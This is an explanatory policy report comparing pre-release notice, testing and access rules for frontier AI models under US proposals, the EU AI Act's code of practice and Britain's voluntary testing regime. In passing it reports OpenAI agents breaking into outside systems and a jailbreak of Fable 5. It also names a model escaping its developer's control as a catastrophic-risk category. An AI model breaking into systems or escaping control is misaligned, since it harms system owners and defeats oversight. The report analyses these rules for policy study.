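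Campaign Legal Center argues that such spending shapes who can run for office and what they do once elected. Some of that influence would be hard to observe. For example, a senator who has watched a super PAC spend millions against a colleague may never introduce a testing bill, leaving no bill to compare with the donors' wishes.

The link between campaign money and the June order is much weaker. Trump wasn't on the ballot, Congress didn't vote on the order, and he signed it five months before the election. Donors also wanted other things. Tech Oversight, a campaign group critical of the industry, lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies pushing for federal law to override state AI laws, an issue that a 30-day review period doesn't affect.

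Donations can be a misleading sign of a company's position. Brockman helped fund a super PAC that campaigned for lighter regulation, but OpenAI reportedly supported the May draft, which included a 90-day review.

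## Notice and testing duties in American legislation

Many of the industry's political donors wanted a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and only Congress can pass one. Some developers would accept new duties in exchange for such a law.

### Why a developer might want a statute

A statute would remain in force after a change of president, unlike the reporting duties in Biden's order. It also usually specifies what a company must file, by when, and how it can appeal. A developer that plans its models a year or more ahead could build those requirements into its schedule.

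A statute would also bind rivals, which a voluntary system can't do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

The third attraction is preemption, mainly because it would protect companies from future state laws. The state laws on frontier models are so far easy to reconcile, though companies often complain that state laws form a patchwork. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. But if one large state required approval before release, it would in effect set the rule for the whole country, because no big developer would give up its customers in California or New York.

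### The preemption bargain

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years without creating federal duties in exchange. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the proposal, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Later proposals would impose federal duties on developers and, in exchange, bar states from adding their own on the same subject.

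The main example is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released it on June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed the June order. The draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the sponsors' main reasons for the draft.

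Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the draft within days. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already started running ads in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. One opponent, quoted in an article carried by ArcaMax, called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled for two decades. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little in exchange, saying that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

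Steinhauser's test is sensible but hard to apply, because states would lose their powers on a fixed date, while the value of the federal duties depends on rules an agency has yet to write and on how well later administrations enforce them. A three-year limit reduces that risk, since states could act again if they were dissatisfied with the federal system, but it also makes the deal less valuable to developers.

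IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* suggests that the draft's timing was connected to Illinois's SB 315, which the state legislature had just passed. SB 315 goes beyond the California and New York laws by requiring independent audits. Each new state law gives developers another reason to campaign for a federal law that would override the state ones.

### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

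State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that reached the governor covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training, a developer had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or help cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill barred release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

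Under the bill, Northfield would have tested the model and decided whether the risk was reasonable, without state testing or approval. If it had planned a release for October 1, it would have run the tests in September and sent the attorney general a statement of compliance by October 31. The bill therefore set a safety standard for release but did not require developers to notify the government beforehand.

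Companies won several changes to the bill. Earlier versions would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In July 2024 Anthropic asked lawmakers to drop the agency and to punish companies for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing safety measures before harm occurred. In August Wiener removed the agency and the perjury provision, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", and limited civil penalties mostly to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it, arguing that Congress should set the rules, and Google and Meta also objected.

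Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked experts for advice, and their report emphasised transparency.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, follows that approach. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary every three months of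 the risks from models they use internally.

The law does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. If Northfield honestly described a serious risk in its report and followed its own framework, it could publish the report and the model at the same time.

OpenAI wanted California to treat a company as compliant with SB 53 if it had a testing agreement with CAISI or had signed the European Union's code of practice. The final law adopts a small part of that idea by letting the emergency services office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet complained that the bill focused on large developers and neglected smaller ones whose models could be as dangerous. Lawmakers kept the revenue threshold but removed a requirement for annual outside audits that would have started in 2030. Anthropic endorsed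 the bill in September 2025.

### New York: the RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still under discussion. Like SB 1047, the RAISE Act set a standard for release. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, send one to state officials and put safeguards in place. The developer could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill's sponsors had already dropped their original proposal for outside audits.

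That month Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill was too broad and that a smaller company could face fines of millions of dollars for a technical mistake. Technology trade groups and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it, and in December Hochul used this power to replace much of the text with language close to California's.

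The revised version dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which addressed Clark's worry about smaller companies. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

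| Text | Main duty before release | Does it ban release of a model that is too dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | Test for critical harm and add safeguards | Yes |
| SB 53 | Publish a report by the day of release | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Adopt a safety protocol and add safeguards | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as signed | Publish a report by the day of release | No |

Neither state ever proposed that its own testers use a model for a set number of days before release. On that point, the voluntary June order asks for more than either state law requires.

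### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It turns one part of the earlier discussion draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Its duties grow with the size of the company. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, which count revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

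| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework, register, undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed outside verifier for continuing assessment |

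Unlike the August framework, the bill does not exempt open-weight models. It treats the release of a model's weights as a change that can require a new report.

#### What the government would learn before release

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, requires the report on a new model "before, or concurrently with," its deployment, so the minimum notice is zero days, as in California. The bill doesn't require developers to give CAISI or any other agency early access to the model.

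One exception could give officials some warning. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons may delay publishing the report if it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time of that release. If Northfield gave its model to trusted partners on these terms on October 1 and released it to the public on October 22, Commerce would receive the report three weeks before the public launch, though possibly not before the partners received the model.

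The bill does more to address models that stay inside a company. It would require large developers to send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use, normally at least every three months. In the earlier example, Northfield finished a dangerous model in January, used it internally and offered it to government testers in September. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials should have heard about the risk by spring, though from Northfield's own summary rather than from testing the model. Very large developers would also have to give their outside verifier access to staff, systems and records, including those for internal models.

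If Congress had passed the bill to take effect on January 1, 2027, the verifiers' first reports might not have arrived until the end of 2028. Commerce would have had until the end of June 2027 to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have had a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, and the verifier up to six months to deliver its first report. This schedule assumes that Commerce would have met its deadline and issued a licence the same day. At the current pace, developers would have released several generations of models before the first reports arrived.

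#### The power to stop a model

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new written finding. Companies that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

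The bill would have changed the dispute over Fable 5 considerably. Unlike the letter Anthropic described, an order under section 8 would have to explain the danger "with reasonable particularity", set criteria for lifting the restriction and, where possible, explain how the company could fix the problem. Anthropic could have demanded a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have had to justify the order, and could then have gone to court. If the jailbreak exposed only minor, known flaws, as Anthropic said, it would almost certainly have fallen short of the threshold.

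Section 8 would also protect developers, because it would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The protection is incomplete, since a future administration could still cite other grounds, such as ordinary export policy. But the bill gives the government a clear power and makes it harder to use vaguer ones, which is close to what Anthropic asked for in June.

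#### Preemption and current status

The preemption in the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects than the freeze in the discussion draft. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the preemption targets. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for people who use AI. A state attorney general could also choose to receive companies' reports and sue over violations of the federal duties.

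The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no further action up to early September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that no AI bill had reached the House floor. VandeHei and Allen noted that there were still no new federal laws on the subject as of December 2. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce this one in a House controlled by Democrats, who quickly rejected the preemption in the June draft.

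### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic's position on federal legislation is the best documented, partly because someone leaked its draft bill. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, the company asked Congress to require independent evaluation of frontier models and argued that preemption should be "surgical". Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal would cover models above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. The government could block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. Amodei wrote at the same time that transparency laws were no longer enough, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two years earlier, Anthropic had asked California not to enforce safety measures before harm occurred.

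The draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to congressional offices looked more cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also preempt some state laws.

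The draft angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. The second criticism has some merit, because officials can currently improvise with export controls but would have to meet a high threshold under the draft. But the same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion and makes its emergency power exclusive. The FRONTIER Act is stronger mainly because it covers more kinds of harm, such as chemical and nuclear weapons, and would also let officials suspend a model's development.

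Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft only put the June proposals into legal language for a few offices that had asked for it, and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, because lawmakers treat a bill that a company circulates as the company's request, so a modest draft can become the most that Congress considers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the text.

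### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Six weeks after the leak, on November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a much stricter law. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but argues that developers need to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

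1. Developers would have to assess a model's risks whenever they start training it or start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outside testers would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
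4. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match.

The power to block training is the largest departure from the June order. It would cover models the company never releases, and officials could use it before the company spent money on training. But they would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, using forecasts and tests of its predecessor, so they would more often block safe models and allow dangerous ones.

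Amodei also now wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points and would accept only very narrow preemption of state law for frontier models. If other developers shared this view, Congress would have less reason to offer preemption. But a bill without it could lose the support of companies that want duties only in exchange for preemption.

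#### How the wait differs from a notice window

Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is similar in length to the 90 days in the May draft, but it starts when training ends and restricts what the developer does with the model internally, whereas a notice window delays the release.

| | June order | Amodei's proposed wait |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 30 days | 60 to 90 days |
| Starts | When the government gets access | When training ends |
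| Ends | At release to trusted partners | When the developer may use the model to build its successor |
| What has to wait | The release | AI research with the new model |

Suppose Northfield finishes training a model on January 1, 2027 and plans to release it on October 1. A 60-day wait before the company could use the model to develop the next one would end on March 2, and the 30-day notice window would start on September 1. The periods would not overlap, and neither could replace the other. If only the wait applied, Northfield could in principle sell the model in January while its own researchers were still not allowed to use it. The researchers could start on January 1 if only the June order applied.

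The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. How much it would slow a company depends on how often the company develops new models. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were released 84 days apart. If their training also ended 84 days apart, and both counted as significant advances, a 60-day wait would leave researchers using an outdated model for 60 of every 84 days, and a 90-day wait would keep them from ever using the newest one.

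Even so, an outdated model may be nearly as useful as a new one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the wait to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. They found that 60 days would postpone superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with an AI model only slightly behind the newest. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". The estimate depends on the assumptions of one speculative forecast, but the reason for the small effect is plausible, and it suggests that a substantial delay would require a much longer wait or additional limits.

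Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company might lengthen this period over time. Gould and Bostock calculate that 14 days would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. These steps probably set the company back more than the 14 days do.

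### Support, and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei first called for a slowdown on September 12, and the four biggest developers endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described political resistance in Washington three days later, and the White House responded that month with a voluntary commitment.

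The statements of November 30 have less in common than VandeHei and Allen suggest in their column "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!", which presents them as another joint appeal. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold. This proposal resembles Amodei's fifth principle. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI, which commits a company to very little. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said there was "no path forward without regulation". As Axios describes the statements, none of the others backs a wait of 60 to 90 days or a government power to block training.

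David Sacks, who had argued for a shorter notice window in May, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were asking for rules that they could afford and start-ups could not. He wrote that the duties were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million.

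According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. That is a reason to regulate small models, but it doesn't address Sacks's complaint about cost. If anything, it confirms the fear that the rules would spread to small developers.

Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a firm that adapts a modest model for its own accounts department would have no duties under them. Whether such a firm was exempt in practice would depend on the definitions. The FRONTIER Act, for example, counts both a model's original training and later fine-tuning towards its threshold, and a carelessly drafted rule of this kind could cover a business that customised someone else's large model.

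The wait is also an odd way to pursue regulatory capture, because it slows the leaders and lets the companies behind them catch up. Audits and resident evaluators fit Sacks's description better, since they cost about the same whatever a company earns. A developer approaching the frontier would have to pay for them while trying to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei acknowledged that calling for regulation had previously brought accusations of regulatory capture. In November he pointed to occasions when Anthropic had given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. The six-week delay is some evidence that he is sincere. But a sincere proposal can still protect the companies that are already ahead, so Sacks's objection has to be judged on who would bear the burden under the final text, which Congress does not have yet.

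## Notice and access rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

While Congress debates its bills, the European Union has a binding law. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to tell officials about a powerful model early, often before training ends, but doesn't guarantee officials access to it before release. Britain has no such law, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the models that developers choose to give it.

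### What triggers a notice to the European Commission

The AI Act's strictest duties for developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. A model normally counts as one if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were building such models.

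The European threshold for training compute is a tenth of the one in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, so a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European rules but not the American ones.

The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of when "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Developers usually know that a model will meet the threshold before it does. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that developers plan training carefully and allocate computing power in advance, so they can know this before they finish training.

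The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. It needn't include test results or a release date, which a developer may not have at that stage. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply if the Commission rejects the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. This partly fixes the usual weakness of a computing threshold, because officials could add a model below the threshold that turned out to be very good at hacking. However, they would probably learn about such a model only after its release. Open-weight models above the threshold are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties, unlike under the August framework in the United States.

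In 2026, a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus left this procedure unchanged. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### What a developer must report before release

The details are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote at the Commission's invitation. Developers don't have to sign it, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets several deadlines. Suppose that Northfield has signed and plans a European release on October 1, 2026:

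- March 1: Northfield books the computers for a training run that will exceed 10²⁵ operations.
- March 15: This is the last day to notify the Commission.
- April 12: Northfield must have confirmed its safety framework, the document that explains how it assesses and reduces risks. The limit is four weeks after the notice and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
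- September 3: Outside evaluators need access by now if they are to have the code's 20 business days.
- October 1: Northfield releases the model and gives the AI Office its Model Report, which covers the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead.
- October 22: This is the latest date for the full report if Northfield uses a permitted delay of 15 business days.

Officials would thus learn of the model 200 days before release, far earlier than under the June order. But they might not learn how dangerous it was until the day of its release. The developer can use the 15-day delay only if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, and it must still send an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model. Even then, officials might not have the full test results until three weeks after launch.

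Developers may redact a Model Report sent to the AI Office only where national security laws require it. The NSA's test and threshold are classified, so an American company might have to leave out its government's assessment of its model's hacking skills, even if that was its most useful evidence. But a signatory couldn't justify a redaction by citing an informal White House request for secrecy, because such a request wouldn't be a law.

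The code also requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that has been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, the developer must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Under the code, evaluators should get deep access where the test calls for it, including the model's chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. A company can normally watch what its testers ask, but here the developer may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. But the developer chooses the evaluators, and none of them has to be a government body.

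### When the AI Office can demand access

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €5 billion in turnover could pay up to €150 million.

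Under Article 92 of the Act, the office can evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies, if documents aren't enough to show this, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. It can ask for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. The Act doesn't tie this power to a release date, and a developer needn't delay a launch just because an evaluation is unfinished. To stop the model, officials would have to use their separate power to restrict or withdraw it.

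The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only where these fall short, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It took its first formal step on August 24, when it sent requests for information to developers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Four days after the requests went out, Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) noted that the office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct.

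The Commission's tone became harsher in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of one of those incidents, OpenAI's July breach, from a company blog post.

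Staffing is another limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the code's chairs said they wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. If ten companies each released a model every 60 days, the unit would face about 61 models a year. Six teams of six people, each spending a month on a model, could test 72 a year, which would barely be enough even if nobody in the unit did anything else. In practice, the office will have to choose which models to test or rely on outside experts.

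Politics may also hold back enforcement. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). An American developer that dislikes a demand from Brussels can therefore also complain to the White House.

### How the terms changed between drafts

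The chairs published a first draft of the code in November 2024, a second in December, a third in March 2025 and the final text that July. No version required official approval before release. The first draft included a request that developers disclose any decisions that would need authorisation from an outside body. A note in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* clarified that developers didn't have to seek such authorisation.

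The clearest change in developers' favour is a later deadline for the safety report. The first draft would have required developers to send the report to the AI Office before making the decisions it concerned, in particular before placing a model on the market. Under the final text, the report is due by the time of release but can arrive up to 15 business days later. Northfield's full report could therefore have moved from some time in September to October 22. The reason given in the final text is to make it easier to place models on the market, but the text does not identify who asked for the change.

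The notification commitment also became less explicit. Under the first draft, a developer would have estimated its computing needs before training and notified the AI Office if the estimate exceeded the threshold. The final code has no separate commitment to do this and relies on Article 52. A company that plans carefully may notify the office on the same date under either version, but the first draft left less room to argue about when a company "knew" it would exceed the threshold.

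The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and gave the AI Office as an example of a tester. The final code does not give the office that role, but it is more specific about what evaluators should get. The third draft included 20 business days as a sign that evaluators had enough time, along with a test of whether the model was stable, meaning that its scores had stopped changing from one snapshot to the next. The final passage on evaluators' time keeps the 20 days but drops the test, so a developer has more freedom over which version it hands over.

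Some changes made the code stricter. The first two drafts required developers to reassess models every six months. The third dropped this fixed schedule to avoid unnecessary work, but the final text partly restored it by requiring each company to update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

### What the industry asked for

Developers and trade groups objected to outside testing in particular. In March 2025, the European branch of the trade association CCIA complained that the third draft still contained burdensome external risk assessments. It also feared that the transparency rules would expose trade secrets. The requirement for outside evaluators remained, though its exceptions make it less burdensome.

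In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties, among them those for general-purpose models. The Commission refused to pause the model rules, but the omnibus later gave the companies much of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses.

The drafters often explained a change as a response to "stakeholder feedback". In the third draft, for example, they narrowed the required forecasts from levels of risk to dangerous capabilities, and let companies produce them jointly through industry groups. Both changes suit developers, but academics and campaigners also sent feedback, and the summaries don't show who asked for each change.

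Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that large developers had privileged access to the drafting. Their main evidence was that the chairs held separate workshops for model providers, while civil society groups had fewer chances to speak. The workshops are undisputed, since the first draft lists responses from a provider workshop among its sources, alongside nearly 430 written submissions.

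Article 56 of the Act gave the Commission a legal basis for treating providers differently. It lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society and academics "may support the process". It also makes sense to ask the companies that will run the tests whether the tests are feasible. But anyone can answer a technical question in writing, and a private workshop lets a company respond to the drafters' doubts before its critics know what it has said. Publishing the minutes would have addressed much of the complaint.

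### Who signed the code

Most leading Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Google publicly warned when it signed that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to notify the Commission and assess its models' risks, because the Act itself requires both, but it has to show in some other way that it complies. By refusing, Meta avoided the code's specific deadlines and evaluation terms, but it has less certainty about what officials will accept.

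xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and objected to other parts of the code as harmful to innovation. The chapter it accepted is the one with the Model Report and the outside evaluators. European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* explains that the other two chapters cover transparency and copyright and are meant for all general-purpose models. At least for xAI, then, the rules on safety testing were easier to accept than the rules on documentation and training data.

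Industry critics of the Act say it diverts money from engineers to lawyers, and Bertuzzi expects that some advanced models may reach Europe a few weeks late. The code doesn't require a delay that long, since evaluators can work while the developer runs its own final checks, and the full report can come after the launch.

### Britain's voluntary access

In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. That November, at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing models before and after release. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), to do its part of the testing.

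The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that developers were asking how long the tests they had agreed to would take and what would happen if the institute found a risk. In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy every country separately and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

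Whether the companies had broken a promise depends on which one is meant. "Priority access" could mean getting a model ahead of other researchers on launch day. The Bletchley agreement mentioned testing before release, but it didn't specify how many days or commit any company to submit every model. Sunak's government had presented the arrangement as firmer than its wording, which made later disappointment likely. Access then improved, and the institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024.

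By December 2025, AISI reported that it had tested more than 30 advanced models, though not all before release. Its access was often deep but brief, and it had no access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch in September 2026. Britain could object to this and to the White House's short-lived request that American testers go first, but it had no legal right to access the models.

### The missing British law

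The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised to turn such commitments into legal duties. The *Government response on cyber security for AI*, published by Britain's technology department (DSIT) in early 2025, repeated the plan. It described "highly targeted" legislation that would set binding requirements for the handful of companies building the most powerful models and strengthen the institute's role.

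Companies had access to ministers while the government was planning the bill. The *Financial Times* reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told executives from firms including Google, Microsoft and Meta in the summer of 2024 that the bill would be narrow and would not expand to cover every other concern about AI. Turning existing promises into law should change fairly little for a developer that keeps them, but more for a company that values being able to skip a test when a launch is close. Developers have said less in public about a British bill than about American ones, partly because the government hasn't introduced one for them to support or oppose in detail.

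A dedicated British AI bill now looks further off. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles first. On November 30, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out a plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

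There is a case for that order because most frontier developers are American, and a company facing a strict British law could launch later in Britain or not at all. Shared rules would also address Clegg's complaint about separate demands from every country. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, so any text that all its members accept will probably require less of developers than a British statute could. Until binding rules exist, AISI will keep depending on the goodwill of companies and the US government.

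### How the three systems compare

| | June order | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 30 days of access | Notice often months ahead; no fixed period of access | No fixed period; from none to 8 days in recent known cases |
| Starting event | Government gets access | Developer knows the model will pass 10²⁵ operations | Developer offers access |
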